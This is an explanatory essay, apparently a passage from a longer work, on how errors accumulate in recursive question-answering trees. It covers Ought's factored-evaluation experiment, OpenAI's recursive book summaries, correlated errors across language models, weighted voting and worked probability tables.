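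In other cases, the quotes lacked context. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, based on quotes in which the characters were "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review made clear that they were immature adults (one was a college graduate), but the second expert could rebut only with short quotes, and no short quote captured this. Nor can a quote show that something is absent from a review. Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals in their own words, but hadn't tested this.

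Collecting more ratings per step wouldn't fix this kind of error. A vote corrects one person's slip, but all the judges of a step see the same quotes and lack the same context, so they make the same errors. Unlike Ought's judges, an ordinary node worker can ask another subquestion, such as what exactly the reviewer was glad about, but it would first have to notice that it was missing context.

The rejections of true claims had more to do with how people built the trees. Mistakes by the expert who wrote the claims or chose the quotes contributed substantially to 8 of the 12. In 6, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as when a reviewer used a whole paragraph of description to convey that a film was good, without stating it in any one sentence.

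Ought listed the flaws of this exploratory experiment. Ought's own staff wrote the claims, chose ones that suited two-level trees and knew the purpose of the experiment. Some judges rated several steps of the same tree, although Ought excluded those who reported that this had influenced them.

There was little follow-up. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong, where a reader later commented that they didn't seem very conclusive and asked why no more had appeared. When another forum user asked if anyone was still researching factored cognition, apart from its use in Ought's research assistant Elicit, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, replied, "Outside of Elicit, not sure." Ought (2023) announced in September that it had made Elicit a separate company, sold it the intellectual property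 and transferred most of its staff. It expected to do very little for the next few years.

### Reasoning from an uncertain step

Ought told its judges to treat the level below as certain, but people may do so without being told. Psychologists studied this in the 1970s as multistage or cascaded inference, which means reasoning from an uncertain intermediate conclusion. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, give the example of a physician who diagnoses an illness from the condition of a patient's lungs, but has to infer that condition from the sound of a thumped chest. The main explanation for how people handle such cases is the best guess hypothesis (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973, *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*). According to this hypothesis, a person settles on the most likely state of the lungs and then reasons as if it were a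 fact.

Suppose illnesses A and B are equally likely, and that 90% of patients with A have fluid in their lungs but only 10% of patients with B do. A colleague examines the patient and reports fluid. If the report were certain, the chance of A would be 90%. But the colleague is right only 70% of the time, whether there is fluid or not, so a report of fluid can come from a correct examination or from a mistaken one:

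chance of the report if the illness is A = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

chance of the report if the illness is B = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34

The chance of A is therefore 66%. The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger signs, with the same colleague.

| Patients who have the sign | Chance of A if the report were certain | Correct chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% with A, 40% with B | 60% | 54% |
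| 90% with A, 10% with B | 90% | 66% |
| 99% with A, 1% with B | 99% | 70% |

No matter how conclusive the sign is, the chance of A can't exceed 70%, which is the colleague's accuracy. The best-guess strategy does the most harm when a subanswer would settle the question if true, because the worker's confidence then depends almost entirely on the child's reliability.

Slovic and colleagues report that laboratory studies consistently found people's judgments more extreme than the correct calculation allows, which they attribute to the best-guess strategy. In *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, Johnson (1974) told 22 soldiers who had recently trained as image interpreters how reliable a source was and how strongly its reports bore on two hypotheses, then asked for the odds. Their odds were usually too cautious, but they didn't fall enough as the source became less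 reliable, and with the least reliable sources the soldiers were generally overconfident.

Johnson concluded that the soldiers worked out what the report would mean if it were true and then scaled this down in proportion to the source's reliability. In the lung example, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of A if the fluid is certain. If the report comes from a colleague who is right half the time, scaling down by half gives 4.5 to 1, or 82%. The odds should be even, because that colleague's report carries no information.

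These people doubted poor sources too little, whereas the judges in the advice studies discounted even good ones. One likely reason is that the judges had already made their own estimates, while Johnson's soldiers had only the reports to go on. A node worker with no opinion on a subquestion is closer to the soldiers' position.

The same arithmetic shows that Ought's formula left out how likely a root claim would be if its subclaim were false. Suppose a root claim rests on one subclaim that is 70% likely to be true, and the root claim is 90% likely if the subclaim is true. The weakest-link rule treats the argument as 70% sound. If the root claim is 10% likely when the subclaim is false, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. If it is 60% likely instead, because there are other good reasons to believe it, the total is 81%. Ought's judges rated only how likely the root claim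 would be if the subclaim were true. If they also rated how likely it would be if the subclaim were false, the software could do the calculation that people find hard, but they would have to make another judgment at each step.

### Summaries built on summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) put people in a similar position on a much larger scale. They trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, which took a person more than 12 hours to read. Software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized every passage, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book, usually after three rounds of combining. Human labellers trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two that it had written.

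Above the lowest level, labellers summarized or judged text that was itself a series of model-written summaries. Wu and colleagues told them to judge a summary only against that text, not against the part of the book it covered. Like Ought's root judges, the labellers had to take the level below as true. However, Ought had other judges rate every subclaim before accepting a claim, whereas no person checked the lower summaries when the finished model summarized a new book.

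In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". If a labeller then compared two summaries at the next level, one that repeated the proposal and one that correctly mentioned a dance because the model remembered the novel, the first would be the accurate one under the instructions. Many such comparisons would train a model to accept its subanswers even when it knows they are wrong, although Wu and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

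Their model didn't always stick to its input. When the researchers gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the characters renamed, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort", a name that no longer appeared in the text. Its summary of a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy mentioned characters who appear only in the trilogy. This was sometimes useful, as when the model supplied the correct name of Anakin Skywalker's daughter.

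To test the final summaries, labellers read 40 popular new books in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors building up at each level. The problem showed only at the end partly because the earlier labellers had not read the books, so a summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from a lower level would have scored well in the step-by-step ratings.

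Bad summaries at one level also made the next level harder to supervise. Labellers agreed less about which of two summaries was better when they found the input incoherent. This may be partly why training on the whole tree worked no better than training on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combined them, though Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out a bug or chance. The labellers' most common complaint was that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. Stringing summaries together probably made this worse.

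Wu and colleagues would have preferred to use the lower summaries only as an aid to the labeller, who could consult the book when they were contradictory or confusing. They didn't try this because their models could read only a short text at a time, and because it would have complicated the software and the labellers' work. With this arrangement, a labeller would probably notice a character who dies in one summary and speaks in the next. But a marriage proposal in a Jane Austen novel is neither contradictory nor confusing, so a labeller would have no reason to look it up. Anyone who suspected the proposal and had access to the whole tree could trace it back to its passage in a few steps.

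## Accuracy of a whole tree under different rules

In OpenAI's book summaries, errors seemed to build up from level to level, but the researchers tried only one way of treating the lower summaries. An invented example shows how much that choice can matter. Each worker above the bottom level of a tree needs the answers to three yes/no subquestions, and its answer is right only if it ends up with all three right. The workers at the bottom (the leaves) are right 90% of the time. A worker above them would get each subanswer right 80% of the time from its own knowledge, and its mistakes are independent of its children's. It never makes a mistake when combining the subanswers.

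### The tree by hand

With one level below the root, a root worker that always accepts its children's answers is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, while one that always uses its own knowledge is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

The worker can also compare each subanswer with its own answer and, if the two differ, ask a fresh child the same subquestion and accept whatever that child answers. The table shows this procedure for one subquestion.

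| What happens | How often | How often the worker ends up right |
|---|---|---|
| Child and node worker are both right | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both are wrong | 0.02 | 0 |
| They contradict each other, and a fresh child decides | 0.26 | 0.26 × 0.9 = 0.234 |

Each subanswer is now right with probability 0.954, and the root answer with probability 0.868. This requires an average of 0.26 extra calls per subquestion, in addition to the worker's own attempt at each one.

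For deeper trees, the same calculation applies again, with each child's accuracy equal to the result for the level below.

| Levels below the root | Always accept | Always use own knowledge | Ask a fresh child on contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.512 | 0.868 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.512 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.512 | 0.754 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.512 | 0.647 |
| 5 | almost 0 | 0.512 | 0.482 |

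Which of the two fixed habits is better depends on whether the tree has one level or two. A leaf is right 90% of the time and the node worker 80%, so the node worker does better to accept its leaves' answers. In a two-level tree, the root's children are nodes that accepted everything, so they are right only 72.9% of the time, and the root worker does better to trust itself. This is the rule for one subanswer applied at each level. Giving every worker the same instruction, such as "trust your sub-agents", would therefore work at the bottom of this tree but reduce accuracy at the top.

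The second column stays at 0.512 only because I assumed that workers know 80% of their subanswers at every level. Questions near the root are usually harder. If the root worker in the two-level tree knew only 60% of its subanswers, using its own knowledge would give 0.216, and always accepting would again be better, at 0.387. Asking a fresh child would give 0.708.

Requiring all three subanswers to be right is also harsh, since a mistake doesn't always change the parent's answer. Suppose instead that every mistake flips the answer, so that two mistakes cancel out. Always accepting then has an accuracy of 0.756 with one level and 0.567 with two, so it is still better than own knowledge (0.608) with one level and worse with two.

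In a deep tree, asking a fresh child means running a whole fresh subtree. With two levels, asking again at every contradiction takes about 14.5 leaf calls on average instead of 9. If the budget covers only one level of checking, it is better to check at the lower level. When the lower nodes ask again and the root accepts its children's answers, the root is right with probability 0.655, for 2.3 extra leaf calls. When only the root asks again, it is right with probability 0.609, for 3.3 extra. Checking at the root takes more calls because contradictions are more common there and each one takes more leaf calls to settle.

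Asking again also fails if the tree is deep enough. When children are wrong 1% of the time, the procedure cuts the error in each subanswer to about 0.4%, but a node needs three subanswers, so its own error is about 1.2%. The error grows by a fifth at each level even under these good conditions. To keep this tree at least 90% accurate at any depth, node workers would have to know about 86% of the subanswers themselves.

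These figures don't show whether the tree was worth building. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) divides a team's error rate by a single agent's on the same task, and a result above 1 means coordination added errors. The two-level tree with fresh children is wrong 17.8% of the time, so it is more accurate than a single worker only if that worker would get the root question wrong more often.

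### When the parent makes the child's mistakes

Asking a fresh child improves accuracy if it corrects more subanswers than it spoils. In the worked tree, the child is wrong and the node worker right on 8% of subquestions, and the fresh child corrects nine in ten of these, which adds 7.2 points. The child is right and the node worker wrong on 18%, and the fresh child spoils one in ten, which subtracts 1.8 points. The net gain of 5.4 points raises subanswer accuracy from 0.90 to 0.954.

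Now let the two share mistakes. The node worker is still right 80% of the time when the child is right, but only 20% of the time when the child is wrong. The corrections fall to 10% × 20% × 90%, or 1.8 points, which is exactly the cost. Each subanswer stays at 0.90 and the root at 0.729, and the extra calls have bought nothing. With even more overlap, asking again makes the tree worse. (This worker's own accuracy is 74%. If it stayed at 80% overall, with the same overlap, the subanswer would reach 0.906, which is hardly better.)

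The fresh child's mistakes matter too. If that child always repeats the first child's answer, asking it changes nothing, however independent the node worker's own knowledge is.

In a tree built from copies of one model, the parent, the child and the fresh child all have the same weights. Their mistakes overlap considerably but aren't identical, because models choose words partly at random and each copy may see different text. Reasoning seems to increase the overlap. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew 74,944 answers from models with a reasoning mode switched on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. The harm to voting was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which a vote could change anything.

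On hard questions, a majority vote among many copies can be less accurate than one copy's answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that for small models, a majority vote over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on most hard science problems. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make that answer more likely to win the vote. Rewording the subquestion may not help much. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that varied prompts leave the errors as correlated as before.

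A new child should therefore differ from the first in something that could have caused the mistake. For example, it could read another source, run code, or be a different model, although using a different model helps less than one might expect.

### How alike different models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. In the smaller group, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%. Wrong answers overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same underlying design, but also between more accurate models from different companies. One pair of models, from Google and Writer, agreed on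 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

If the questions in a tree have several possible answers, this figure determines how often two wrong workers disagree, which gives the parent some warning. At 60%, they disagree in 40% of cases. With yes/no questions, as in the worked tree, two wrong workers always agree. The figure doesn't include how often both are wrong together, and whether asking again is worthwhile depends on that. A designer needs to measure how often the node worker is right on the questions its child gets wrong, because this can't be calculated from the two workers' accuracies.

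Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. A grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company. A parent that grades its child's answers to estimate the child's reliability would overestimate that reliability for the same reason.

Newer measurements are consistent with this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. The study attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors. That is probably only part of the explanation, because an equal vote also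 lets weak models outvote the best one, which would lower accuracy even if their errors were independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, and the study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since any sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, and the human figures come from other research. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a single-author preprint, gives a formula for what such a group is worth. With n members and a correlation of γ between their errors:

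effective number of independent members = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Three models with a correlation γ of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1. As the number of members grows, this effective number approaches 1/γ, so at a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand members are worth only about ten independent ones.

### Weighting answers by their record

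A worker with several answers to the same question can do better than count them. Nitzan and Paroush worked out how in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), where one example is a firm run by its heads of production, marketing and personnel, who share a goal but may differ in how often they are right. For a yes/no question with both answers equally likely beforehand, and members whose errors are independent, the best weight for a member who is right with probability p is:

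weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The answer with the larger total weight wins. With natural logarithms, a worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one at 80% gets 1.39, one at 70% gets 0.85, and one at 50% gets zero. Suppose a 90% child answers yes, while a 70% child and the node worker, at 80%, both answer no. The total for no is 2.23 against 2.20 for yes, so the worker should answer no, though it will be right only about 51% of the time.

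In the worked tree, any two of the answers from the first child, the node worker and the fresh child outweigh the third. When the first child and the node worker contradict each other, taking the fresh child's answer always gives the majority answer, so no other way of using the three answers is more accurate. The node worker should overrule two agreeing children only if it is at least 98.8% sure.

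These weights require known accuracies. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, studied how to set the weights when the only evidence is a record of verified answers. Inserting the observed share of right answers into the formula works well with long records but badly with short ones. A child that answered three out of three questions correctly would get infinite weight, and nobody could overrule it. For short records, they analyse a cruder weight, the observed share minus one half, which can't exceed 0.5 but also can't make full use of one highly reliable child.

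Weighting samples from one model by its confidence may not help at all. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, question set and model, and none clearly beat a plain majority vote. High token probability could even predict a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. Software that uses token probabilities to choose between the parent's and the child's answers, as in ClashEval's correction, therefore needs separate testing in each mode.

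### Checks at every node

The first column of the table of levels is a special case of a formula in *Odds Law*. If each node has b children and combines them correctly with probability ρ, the accuracy of a tree with d levels is:

r(d) = ρ × r(d − 1)^b

With b = 3, ρ = 1 and a leaf accuracy of 0.9, this gives the 0.729 and 0.387 above. If combining fails one time in ten (ρ = 0.9), accuracy is 0.656 one level above the leaves, 0.254 at two levels and 0.015 at three.

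Aksu's remedy is a check that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the ratio of these rates, Λ, is 4, so passing the check multiplies an answer's odds of being right by four. In the preprint's example, a tree of 121 nodes, each starting with a 55% chance of being right, reaches 99% accuracy overall if every node's answer passes seven such checks. Aksu concludes that recursion can stay reliable at any depth if and only if checks with Λ above 1 exist.

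The node worker in the worked tree seems to meet this condition, because its own knowledge agrees with 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Yet accuracy fell below 0.512 at five levels when the worker asked a fresh child after each contradiction. The theorem requires more checks per node as the tree grows, and each check must bring new evidence, so consulting the same memory seven times counts as only one check.

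The difference matters even more if the worker keeps asking until a child agrees with it, which is how Aksu's check works. The formula predicts 97% accuracy because it assumes that errors in repeated checks are independent. But a worker with a false memory will reject every right answer until some child makes the same mistake. Under this rule, a worker always ends up with its own answer, so it is right 80% of the time, after an average of 2.9 calls per subquestion.

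This mathematics goes back to John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*, on building reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail. His basic part takes three inputs, returns the majority value and malfunctions with probability ε. If the inputs carry different messages, each wrong with probability at most η, the error can reach ε + 3η, so it grows at every step. If they are independent copies of one message, it is at most:

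ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Repeating this step keeps errors from accumulating only if ε is below 1/6. At ε = 8%, the error settles at about 10%. Von Neumann's full construction, which alternates computing with restoring, needed ε to be below 0.73% and roughly tripled the number of parts for each added step of depth.

Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, gives exact noise limits for tree-shaped networks of gates. The limit is again 1/6 for gates with three inputs, and Unger proved that it is about 8.9% for gates with two. Above these limits, there are functions that no such network can compute reliably, however large.

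In a question tree, ε is the rate at which workers combine good subanswers badly. The worked tree sets ε to zero, and asking a fresh child when there is a contradiction then gives accuracies of 0.868, 0.822 and 0.754 over three levels. At an ε of 5%, these fall to 0.825, 0.720 and 0.564. The limits for gates don't apply directly to question trees, because a gate has only its inputs, while a node worker can also use what it knows.

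### Close votes and unanimous ones

A parent that can check only some answers might naturally pick those on which its children disagree. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, tested this by calculating exact probabilities for nine yes/no votes. Each worker is wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases, but much more often in the 10% of cases where the workers share a failure, such as a bad source. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's answer. The table gives the final error rate when the verifier checks about a quarter of cases.

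| Worker error during a shared failure | No checks | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

In the milder case, the model's settings imply that the majority is wrong in 26% of five-to-four votes and 10% of unanimous ones, so it makes sense to check close votes. When workers are wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure, many more of those failures produce a unanimous wrong answer. The majority is then wrong in 24% of unanimous votes, 21% of five-to-four votes and only 4% of six-to-three votes. A rule that checks the closest votes does worse than checking at random, because it uses most of its checks on six-to-three votes, where the majority is nearly always right.

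A designer who doesn't know which case applies can find out by checking a sample of unanimous answers as well as the close ones, because checking only disagreements would never reveal the problem.

The verifier has to be immune to the shared failure. If it is always wrong when that failure occurs, checking every case gives an error of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking none, and the best policy tested is to check only the five-to-four votes, which gives 10.39%. A parent that is a copy of its children and has read the same source is likely to be this kind of verifier.

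Krishnamaneni also compared ways of passing the votes upward. The nine workers report to three branch leads, who report to the root. The final error is 12.42% if each lead passes on only its majority answer and 11.57% if it passes on how many of its three workers answered yes. Without shared failures, the figures are 3.02% and 1.96%. Passing on only the majority loses accuracy in cases such as two yes votes in each of two branches and none in the third, where the root receives two yes answers out of three although five of the nine workers answered no. Passing the count adds one bit to each message and always gives the same result as a direct vote.

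In the worked tree, after one level of asking again, a node whose subanswers were never in dispute is right 92% of the time, and a node that needed a fresh child for all three subanswers is right 73% of the time. The parent treats the two alike if both return only "yes".

Krishnamaneni calculated all of these results from invented rates and ran no language models. The calculations also assume that every check uses the same amount of resources and that all workers are equally skilled.

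### Where real trees differ

The worked tree assumes that a worker always acts on a contradiction. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs with contradicting evidence, agents did so in only about one in ten. If a node worker asked a fresh child about only one in ten contradictions and accepted the rest, the one-level tree would be right with probability 0.742 instead of 0.868. Agents probably act on contradictions more often than one time in ten, because that count leaves out successful runs.

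The tree also depends on every child getting the right question. When a parent garbles the task, as some managers did in those runs, asking a fresh child doesn't help, because it receives the same wrong question.

The calculation also treats mistakes on sibling subquestions as independent. Real trees may do better than the table if mistakes cluster because some topics are hard for every child. Fewer nodes then receive a wrong subanswer, which helps when a node needs every subanswer to be right. If the leaves are all right or all wrong together, always accepting gives 0.9 at any depth. Mistakes shared between parent and child are harmful, however, because they take away the parent's chance of noticing a wrong subanswer.
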